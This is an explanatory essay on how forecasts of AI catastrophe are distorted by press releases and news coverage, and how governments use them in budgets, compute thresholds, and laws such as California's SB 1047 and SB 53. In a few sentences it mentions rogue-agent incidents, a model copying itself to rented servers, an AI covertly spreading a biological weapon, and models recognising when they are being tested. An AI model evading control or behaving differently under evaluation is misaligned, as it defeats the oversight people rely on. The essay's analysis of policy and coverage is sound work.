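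Track records are more useful for the separate steps of a forecast. Forecasters have often underestimated what AI can do in tests and overestimated how quickly fakes or automation would disrupt society. Somebody assessing the 10-billion-dollar outage should therefore distrust a low estimate for the first step, an agent's ability to disable the system. They should not let rapid progress on that step raise their estimate for the last one, the size of the loss, without separate evidence about banks and their backups.

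## How news coverage changes a forecast

Most people, including most ministers, hear about forecasts of AI harm from the news rather than from the papers, surveys or posts where forecasters make them. By the time it reaches the news, a forecast can lose its date, its conditions or the name of the person who believes it. Researchers have measured such losses most thoroughly in health reporting, where they can compare a news story with the press release and the scientific paper behind it.

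### From paper to press release to story

In a 2014 study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they announced and 668 news stories about those papers. They called a release exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for instance by claiming a cause where the paper had found only a correlation. About a third of releases did this. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 percent of the stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. For animal research, 86 percent of stories overstated what the results meant for people when the release did, compared with 10 percent when it did not.

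Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the press releases universities sent them. Sumner and colleagues can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a scientist who exaggerates to the press office may also exaggerate to a reporter. But they found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, and a later randomised trial with British press offices found no sign that careful wording reduced coverage.

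Companies seem to set much of the agenda in AI coverage. A Reuters Institute study of British news in 2018 found that nearly 60 percent of articles about AI concerned companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures predate ChatGPT, so the shares may have changed. But in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon says reporters still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says coverage lacks follow-up stories about whether the products worked.

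Scientists complain about exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated threats. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020) reports interviews with 18 British and Canadian researchers who used AI to study health. Thirteen brought up hype, and one said that reporters wrote about AI as though it came "from the films". The interviewees had volunteered, so they may have been unusually annoyed with the press, but a small analysis of 90 newspaper articles also found sensationalism. Samuel and colleagues paid special attention to headlines and opening paragraphs, citing research that more than 40 percent of readers stop at the headline and that 59 percent of shared news links are never clicked. People who read only the headline miss any conditions on a forecast that appear later in the article.

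### Whether alarming headlines crowd out other worries

Critics of extinction forecasts often say that these forecasts distract people from harms AI is already doing, much as Nordmann feared that speculation would waste scarce ethical concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

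The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher.

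This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias. But the participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could rate all of them highly. Editors and legislators have to choose between subjects because front pages and sitting days are limited. The participants also saw only five headlines in a single session, so the results can't show how months of coverage affect those choices. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same newspapers and committees over time and record which subjects lost space or hearings when extinction was in the news.

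### Five statements about the end of humanity

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, then posted a similar warning. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes all three at length.

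The next day, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure, and NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports his full answer. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Senator Ted Cruz telling a talk-show audience that same day about a number he had once heard from Elon Musk. The five statements are easy to confuse.

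| Speaker | Event | By when | Probability | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade | None | A claim about what AI developers believe |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years, so by September 2036 | More than 10 percent | A personal view; the risk from present models is low |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | The next few years | None | Also a claim about developers' beliefs, in a personal capacity |
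| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10 percent is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate |
| Musk, as Cruz recalled him | AI "destroys humanity" | No date | 10 to 20 percent | None |

Several writers merged the dates of separate forecasts. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) opened by reporting that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's ten years run to 2036 and Marks named no year. A column in The Irish Times combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, giving a more than 10 percent chance that everybody would be dead by the 2030 World Cup. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk before that tournament would be only about 4 percent, but Hubinger did not say it was evenly spread. He fears a superintelligence that does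 not exist yet, so the risk by 2030 depends on when he expects it to arrive, which he did not say in his post.

Writers also changed whose belief the forecast was. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* presented the warning as what "his company believes". Hubinger had encouraged this reading by writing that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, but he introduced the number with "I personally think". The Irish Times column credited the number to a "whistleblower", a word that other outlets had used for Coxon. The word fits even Coxon only loosely, because he said in an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

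The word "could" caused a subtler problem. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* can mean that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of becoming able to kill everyone, or of actually doing so. The first reading is a claim about capability, and it must be at least as likely as the second, which is a claim about risk. Hubinger's wording allows both readings, so a reporter would have had to ask him which he meant. Academics make the same slip. Hoes and Gilardi describe a well-known survey result as a 5 percent probability that AI "could result" in outcomes such as extinction.

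Both men also said that today's systems are not the danger. The CBS report left out Hubinger's remark that present models pose a low risk, though he may have posted it after the reporters filed their story. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* includes that sentence, but its headline is about AI killing us all by 2030.

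### What happened to Hinton's caveat

Hinton told *Newsnight* that it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent, that 10 percent seemed not unreasonable, and that nobody really knows how to estimate it. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), the programme's post on X opened with the presenter repeating the 10 percent figure, Hinton saying "Yes", and the presenter replying "Wow… oh my God." Anyone who read only those lines saw the figure without his doubts about it.

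Hinton's agreement with Hubinger looked like a second opinion, but it was only partly one, because the presenter had told him Hubinger's number and asked for a reaction. Hinton had been giving a similar figure since 2023, so he was not just repeating what he heard, but neither man had shown a calculation that the other could check.

In October Hinton told the *Guardian* that the chance of AI causing extinction over the coming decades was 10 to 20 percent. The Chinese news site ifeng covered the interview in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had objected that the number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10 percent chance of overturning. Yet the site's headline gave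 10 to 20 percent as the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. If Hinton means the figure to convey "seriously worrying", reporters should not present it as an estimate and officials should not use it in calculations. The car comparison also makes the figure look like an estimate, because engineers can measure how often a car overturns.

### From the post to Congress

Solender's (2026) *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* reports that within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. According to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, the response was broader than the response to earlier warnings by AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom take part in these debates.

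The warning mostly drew new attention to existing proposals. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he and a Republican colleague had introduced in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, to require a kill switch in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the post to promote their ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reports that Casar called for hearings and for the ban to pass. A kill switch would work only if people noticed the danger in time and the system could not prevent them from using the switch. A ban would work only if someone could define superintelligence and detect an attempt to build it. Coxon's post supports none of these assumptions, so legislators can't use it to choose between the bills.

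Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it highly concerning. But he repeated a number Musk had given on a podcast the year before, and the audience heard neither its date nor a definition of "destroys". Forecasts can thus enter politics without going through a newspaper.

Solender's headline also exaggerated the political response. In the article, the Republican leaders who controlled Congress showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four sitting days left before the election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* reported that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall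 Street Journal* report, found little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass anything.

### Deference, marketing or a fair warning

An essay in Prospect finds "dismayingly" little questioning of where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and suggests this is because reporters assumed that the people who build a technology must know best. In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender complains that critics outside the industry end up in a "sceptics box". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for a British campaign group, says that journalists repeated round numbers and seldom asked for evidence.

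The merged dates and missing caveats support this reading, but some reporters did better. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon had not called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. The *Wall Street Journal*'s explainer, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, described possible routes to extinction, such as an AI system that secretly spreads a biological weapon. Nobody has counted how many stories were of each kind. A researcher could do so by taking a sample of September's coverage and recording whether each story that gave the 10 percent figure also said whose estimate it was, when he made it and what he said about present models.

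VandeHei and Allen called insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. This argument works for some claims but not others. An employee can know that progress inside the company is faster than the public thinks, and METR's investigation of Anthropic later gave that claim some support. But employees with access to a model in 2026 can learn much less from it about whether a future superintelligence would want to kill people or be able to. Working with AI also doesn't always make people fear it. The health researchers whom Samuel and colleagues interviewed in 2019 found the technology useful but unexciting, though they were using much weaker systems.

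Others think the warnings were marketing. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) writes that the technology industry persuaded the press to panic over claims with hardly any basis in reality. Jones uses the term "criti-hype" for a company advertising its product's power by criticising it. The evidence suggests that Coxon's own warnings were not marketing. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company of irresponsibility too.

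The warnings may also have cost the companies money. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that Sam Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns as the main reason. Globes acknowledges that OpenAI might have planned the delay anyway, and Anthropic went ahead with its own sale. Big Technology, a newsletter, argues that nobody would design a marketing campaign that invites pauses and hearings just before two enormous share sales. This is persuasive about September, but other company statements could still have been marketing, since campaigns sometimes backfire. The newsletter adds that speaking out can bring a researcher podcast appearances, book deals and jobs.

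Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks raised the opposite suspicion by sharing posts about whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that campaign on AI risk. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

The remaining view is that this was a sincere warning and deserved its prominence. The evidence best supports its sincerity. Coxon gave up money, colleagues still in their jobs publicly agreed with him, and VandeHei and Allen had heard similar fears from dozens of employees over several months. Big Technology accepts that the fear is real but calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Whether the warning deserved so much space depends on what was new in it. As the essay in Prospect points out, people have predicted extinction by AI for years, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* dates from 2014.

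Hubinger made the newest and most useful claim in his next sentence, that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. He was in charge of the work and was describing its present state, so reporters could test the claim by asking Anthropic for its plan and showing the answer to outside researchers. The claim deserved the headline more than the percentage did. The warning was probably sincere and much of the coverage too deferential, especially about the percentage, which reporters were least able to check.

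### Calm coverage loses conditions too

In October Bloomberg published an editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, which says that "numerous technical analyses" have found threats of extinction all but implausible. It names none of them, so readers can't look up what the analysts assumed. It correctly points out that experts have reached no consensus that extinction is likely, but they haven't agreed that it is unlikely either.

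The editorial attributes recent incidents with rogue agents to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate. It may well be right about the causes, but this is reassuring about the next incident only if companies adopt those practices and the practices still work against more capable agents. The editorial doesn't argue for either assumption. Huang's remark that Hinton's predictions are "all wrong" has a similar gap, because nobody can yet say that Hinton is wrong about the coming decades, even though he was wrong about radiologists.

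### Before repeating a figure

Reporters and commentators can start with the questions for anyone who offers a percentage, such as whose number it is and what event it covers. They can ask the source these questions or check whether their own draft answers them.

1. Did the same person give the number and the date? If not, leave them in separate sentences.
2. Does the number refer to what AI could do or to what it will do?
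3. What does the speaker think about the systems people use today? If the answer is "low risk", it belongs near the number.
4. What is the number for? Harford notes that people make predictions to start a conversation, to get attention or to build a reputation, as well as to help somebody decide. Hinton says that he gives his to convey seriousness, and a reporter can quote him on that.
5. What has this person seen that others have not, and which part of it could somebody outside the company check?
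6. Did the second expert reach a figure independently, or only react to the first one?
7. When will you return to the story? Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. An editor can ask him now what "out of control" would look like and put a date in the diary.
8. Would the headline and first sentence be accurate if people read nothing else? For Hubinger's post, an accurate opening might be: "A senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 above 10 percent. He calls this a personal view, considers today's models low-risk, and says the company has no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence."

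## How governments rely on forecasts and how they can test them first

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, used a forecast about AI to argue for a more flexible European Union budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reposted her speech.

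### A date in a budget speech

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited professional knowledge and scientific literature, and named four people: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the reply. If so, officials may have looked for some of the references only after the speech.

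On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025), and more than 200 people eventually signed. In their letter, reproduced on the Czech blog page *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they call the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They blame the three executives and leave out Bengio, an academic. Even with Bengio as a source, the Commission would still have to show where he gave the date. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson replies that the Commission is not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress is faster than older forecasts suggested.

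That reply fits the speech only if AI can "approach" human reasoning and still fall well short of it, but then it is hard to say what would have proved von der Leyen wrong. A supporter could cite AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad two months after her speech. The Leiden Declaration, which more than 150 professors backed in June 2026, rejects inferring general reasoning ability from that kind of result. Geo.tv's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quotes the declaration's warning that publicity can "misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks as metrics" for general reasoning.

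Von der Leyen's budget argument didn't depend on the forecast that AI would reach human-like reasoning in 2026. She complained that the EU commits 90 percent of its money in advance, in a budget designed in 2019 and 2020. If AI is hard to predict, that is a reason to hold more money back, whether human-like reasoning is one year away or thirty. If the Commission had known it would arrive in 2026, it could have budgeted for it immediately.

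The forecast matters more for spending on AI itself. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) point out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) blames a fear of missing out for the Commission's retreat from its own digital rules. These critics may be right, but ordinary demand for computing could also justify new data centres. To find out how much the forecast contributed, somebody would have to remove it from the plan and check how many data centres the remaining reasons justify.

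Hopeful claims enter speeches in the same way. Science|Business reports that the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, appears to have taken a claim about AI from a study reporting that AI tools raised corporate scientists' patent filings by 39 percent. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that the study was the source. MIT disowned the study in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the paper's provenance. A quick search for the paper's title would have revealed this.

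In September 2026 von der Leyen again relied on chief executives, this time for their warning that it was time to slow down on models that improve themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). The objection of 2025 still applies, since a slower race may benefit the leading companies. But she also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which outsiders can examine, and her measures would cost little. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) lists a meeting with the developers and joint work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation and early warning. Evaluation would be worth funding even if the executives were wrong, because the Commission would need it to discover their mistake.

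The Commission has some capacity to do this. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on* reports that more than 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit. The Commission's access to AI models is less certain. In May 2026, Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, but that the Commission and Anthropic had not yet discussed access after four or five meetings.

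### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

A forecast can also enter a law as a number in a definition. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

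A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would take just over the threshold.

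Compute appeals to legislators because a developer knows the figure before training starts, and because training on this scale costs too much for universities and most start-ups. Legislators who rely on it assume that danger rises with compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but the link has weakened. If algorithms improve by about 200 percent a year, the rate in Scott Alexander's retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's forecast, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴. By the rule of six, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Developers also let models reason for longer when they answer, which uses compute that the training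 total doesn't include. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than the older GPT-4.5.

A fixed threshold also covers more harmless models every year as chips get cheaper. The EU's legislators allowed for the threshold to include harmless models and miss risky ones. A developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk or change the threshold.

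Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that governments should use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, and should base developers' obligations on test results. This is sensible, because examining a harmless model wastes little effort. But the approach still fails if a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold and is never tested. A good signpost of this problem would be the first model below the threshold to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an office network.

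### A bill that both sides called dangerous

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

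Supporters, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, warned that such models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Their case for the bill also assumed that developers' tests would reveal the danger in time and that the threat of a lawsuit would change what developers did. OpenAI opposed the bill, writing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The forecast of departures assumed that moving would help companies avoid the bill, but it applied to companies that did business in California wherever their offices were. Opponents' worry about models that anyone can download was better founded, because a developer who publishes a model can't control how others modify it but could still have been liable for some modified versions.

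Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but said that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That concern supports a wider law at least as much as it supports a veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and a crude threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light.

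Nobody can score the supporters' forecast, because the law they wanted never took effect. The opponents' forecast is partly testable. If developers stay in California under SB 53, that is only weak evidence against the predicted exodus, because SB 53 requires much less of them than the proposed law would have.

### Who has to prove what

The fight over SB 1047 reflected a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. In 2024, and again in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and many colleagues called for AI policy to be based on scientific evidence. Strong arguments support this. Rules written on thin evidence may target the wrong thing. For example, a compute threshold misses a dangerous model that is small. Companies and users start paying for a rule on the first day, while its benefit depends on a forecast. A rule is also hard to remove once officials and lawyers have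 built their work around it, and a false alarm makes the next warning easier to ignore.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, adds that governments need to know what scientists agree on, and that nobody organises such agreement for AI. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to try. He would model the process on the IPCC, whose authors reach agreement through discussion without voting, use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood and attach dissenting comments. But the IPCC has produced only six main reports in 37 years, which is slow for a field where four new frontier models came out during a single laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices. A conference could probably agree faster on how to run a test than on what the results mean for 2030.

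In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticise the demand for evidence before regulation. They argue that the available evidence is already biased, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release, and because researchers find it easier to study harms that they can count or that have happened before. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect new and diffuse harms. It also favours the industry, which can keep selling while the research goes on. For decades, tobacco and fossil-fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

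The tobacco comparison works well for harms that AI companies can already observe in their own records, but less well for extinction, where the decisive evidence may not exist in anyone's records. Despite their slogans, the two camps both want policy to produce more evidence. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to do this, for example by making developers register models, report incidents and let outsiders test them. Bommasani and colleagues call for more disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers. They still disagree about whether a government may restrict what companies build or release before that evidence arrives.

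Bengio and colleagues call this choice between acting too early and too late the evidence dilemma. It is less severe for measures that a government can undo. A legislature can reasonably adopt a reporting duty on modest evidence because it can repeal the duty later, but it needs more evidence for a ban that closes down a line of research. The same reasoning applies to doing nothing, which can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle says that precautionary measures should be proportionate, open to review as science advances, and clear about who must produce the missing evidence.

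Different policies also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base safety measures on what AI systems can do, and on whether those abilities change an existing balance, such as the one between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Governments should not wait for deaths before setting safety rules. Policies on jobs, such as retraining clerks on a large scale, can wait for observed effects in the labour market, and a benchmark result is not enough to justify them.

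### Commitments that wait for an observation

An if-then commitment is a promise to take specified steps if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do that, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get such help from it.

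The "then" in this commitment has no force until somebody observes the "if", so nobody has to agree on a date. This differs from the similar sentences Nordmann criticised, where people forgot the "if" and acted on the "then". The commitment still assumes that tests will detect the ability before criminals do. It also assumes that the safeguard will be ready when it is needed, so work on it has to begin while the "if" is still a forecast.

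Mengesha and colleagues identify further problems. Developers' thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Commercial pressure discourages developers from keeping the promise. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has been to slow down only if rivals take measures that it can verify. A developer's commitment binds only that developer. If a model copies itself to rented servers, a government needs to know which agency would notice, which would take charge, and whether it could legally order the servers' owner to switch them off.

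### Choosing what works in several futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out robust decision-making in 2003. The analyst tests each policy in many possible futures, looks for one that does acceptably in most of them, and then studies the futures in which it fails. The following invented example has only three futures and three policies. The figures are the combined cost of the policy and any damage, in billions of dollars.

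| Policy | Agents stay weak | Agents get strong, defenders keep up | Agents get strong, defenders fall behind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 2 | 40 | 32 |
| Backups and drills | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Ban on agents in critical systems | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Regret is how much more a policy costs than the cheapest policy in the same future. In the worst future, taking no new measures costs the government 40 billion dollars, while the cheapest policy, a ban, costs 8 billion, so the regret of taking no new measures is 32 billion. Backups and drills are never the cheapest choice, but their regret is at most 3 billion dollars in any future.

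Choosing a policy from the table still requires a rough estimate of probabilities. If the first two futures are equally likely, backups have the lowest average cost whenever the chance of the worst future is between about 6 and 71 percent. Two advisers who put that chance at 10 and 60 percent can therefore both recommend backups. An adviser who puts it at 1 percent would recommend doing nothing, and the minister would have to settle that disagreement.

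The table also shows which assumption to investigate. The choice of backups depends on the assumption that they would hold the total cost in the worst future to about 10 billion dollars. If the true figure were above 16 billion, the ban would have the smaller maximum regret. A realistic exercise in which agents attack both the main system and the backups would therefore help the minister more than another survey about dates. Real analyses use thousands of futures, but they can still miss one that nobody thought of.

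### Planning by what a government can do

Britain ranked pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues report that its preparations did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. Even a good guess about the type of disaster can produce a plan that is too narrow. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, so many AI scenarios never reach response planning.

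Capability-based planning begins with what the government would need to be able to do. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the scenarios came from four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid near-duplicates, the team chose three yes-or-no features for each class, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. A lack of variety had skewed the list of capabilities that American planners drew up earlier, because 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

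Only one of the 13 capabilities the team rated seemed available without special preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of them at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. The pilot is too small to base a budget on, but it supports two cheap steps that make sense anyway: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking that officials have working contacts at AI developers and in allied governments.

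Because the method assigns no probabilities, every scenario on the list counts equally, so whoever writes the list sets the priorities. A list with ten scenarios about rogue AI and one about a software bug will favour tools against rogue AI. Officials should publish the list and let sceptics add to it.

### Review dates and outside checks

A legislature can allow for a forecast's uncertainty by requiring regular reviews of the law. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to review the law as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would double 11 times in four years, so these reviews would be too slow on their own. It helps that the Commission can change the compute threshold between reviews. California's SB 53 has a quicker schedule. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether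 to update definitions such as "frontier model", though the legislature still has to act on the advice.

A useful signpost clause specifies what officials will measure, who will measure it, and who must respond by when. A law on AI agents in banks, for example, might require a regulator to review the rules within 90 days of an independent test in which agents beat a live security team more than half the time. The drafters, like the assumption-based planners at RAND, would choose that event before anyone knew which side it would help. The clause must also provide money for the test, because otherwise nobody will know whether agents have reached that threshold.

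Outside evaluators can supply such measurements if the law gives them something to evaluate. SB 1047 would have required an annual audit. SB 53 does not, but it requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws depend on an official who can work out what caused a reported incident and contain it.

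An audit can also leave assumptions untested. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety plan may pass the company even if the plan assumes that no model can recognise a test. A legislature that wants to know whether a forecast is sound has to ask the auditor to examine its assumptions too, and let the auditor publish the result. METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows how much readers lose when they can't see the evidence. Sarma and colleagues want several institutions to stress-test influential forecasting models, and want those institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict.

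### What official guidance already requires

Governments already have rules for checking forecasts, some of which they adopted after expensive mistakes. In October 2012 the British government cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after finding errors in its modelling. A review by Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's top official, recommended in 2013 that every model behind a major decision have a named senior owner. The owner confirms that the model was adequately checked and that its users understand its main assumptions and limits and are using the results appropriately.

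The Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015) turned this into general guidance. It recommends analysis that is repeatable, independently checked and explicit about its uncertainty, with more checking where more is at stake. The *Green Book*, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies, adds switching values. A switching value is the value an input would need to reach for a different option to become the better one, such as the 16 billion dollars in the example above. In the United States, the White House budget office's Circular A-4 (2003) calls for a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule would have economic effects of more than a billion dollars a year.

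Foresight guidance covers cases where nobody has a trustworthy model. The British government's *Futures Toolkit* includes policy stress-testing, in which officials test a draft policy against several scenarios, note where it fails and change it. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 that other departments could use in these tests.

Most of this guidance covers models, spending and formal proposals. It may not apply to a claim in a speech or a number that a minister remembers from a podcast, so officials need a test they can finish before the speech.

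### One week, then one month

The test below starts with the checks that take the least effort, and an official can stop as soon as it's clear that the decision doesn't depend on the forecast. The last column applies the test to von der Leyen's 2025 sentence.

| Day | Task | Result for the 2025 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Write down the event, the date and the decision that relies on them. | "Approach human reasoning" has no test. The decision is a more flexible budget. |
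| Tuesday | Find the original statements. Check who made them, what they meant and what they stood to gain. | The Commission named four people, three of whom run companies that sell AI or its chips. It needs a dated quotation from each. |
| Wednesday | Delete the forecast and argue for the decision again. | The case for flexibility survives, so the official can cut the date and skip Thursday. |
| Thursday | If the case fails, list what has to be true, grade the evidence for each item and estimate how wrong the weakest could be before the advice changed. | This would be necessary for a plan to triple data-centre capacity because of AGI. |
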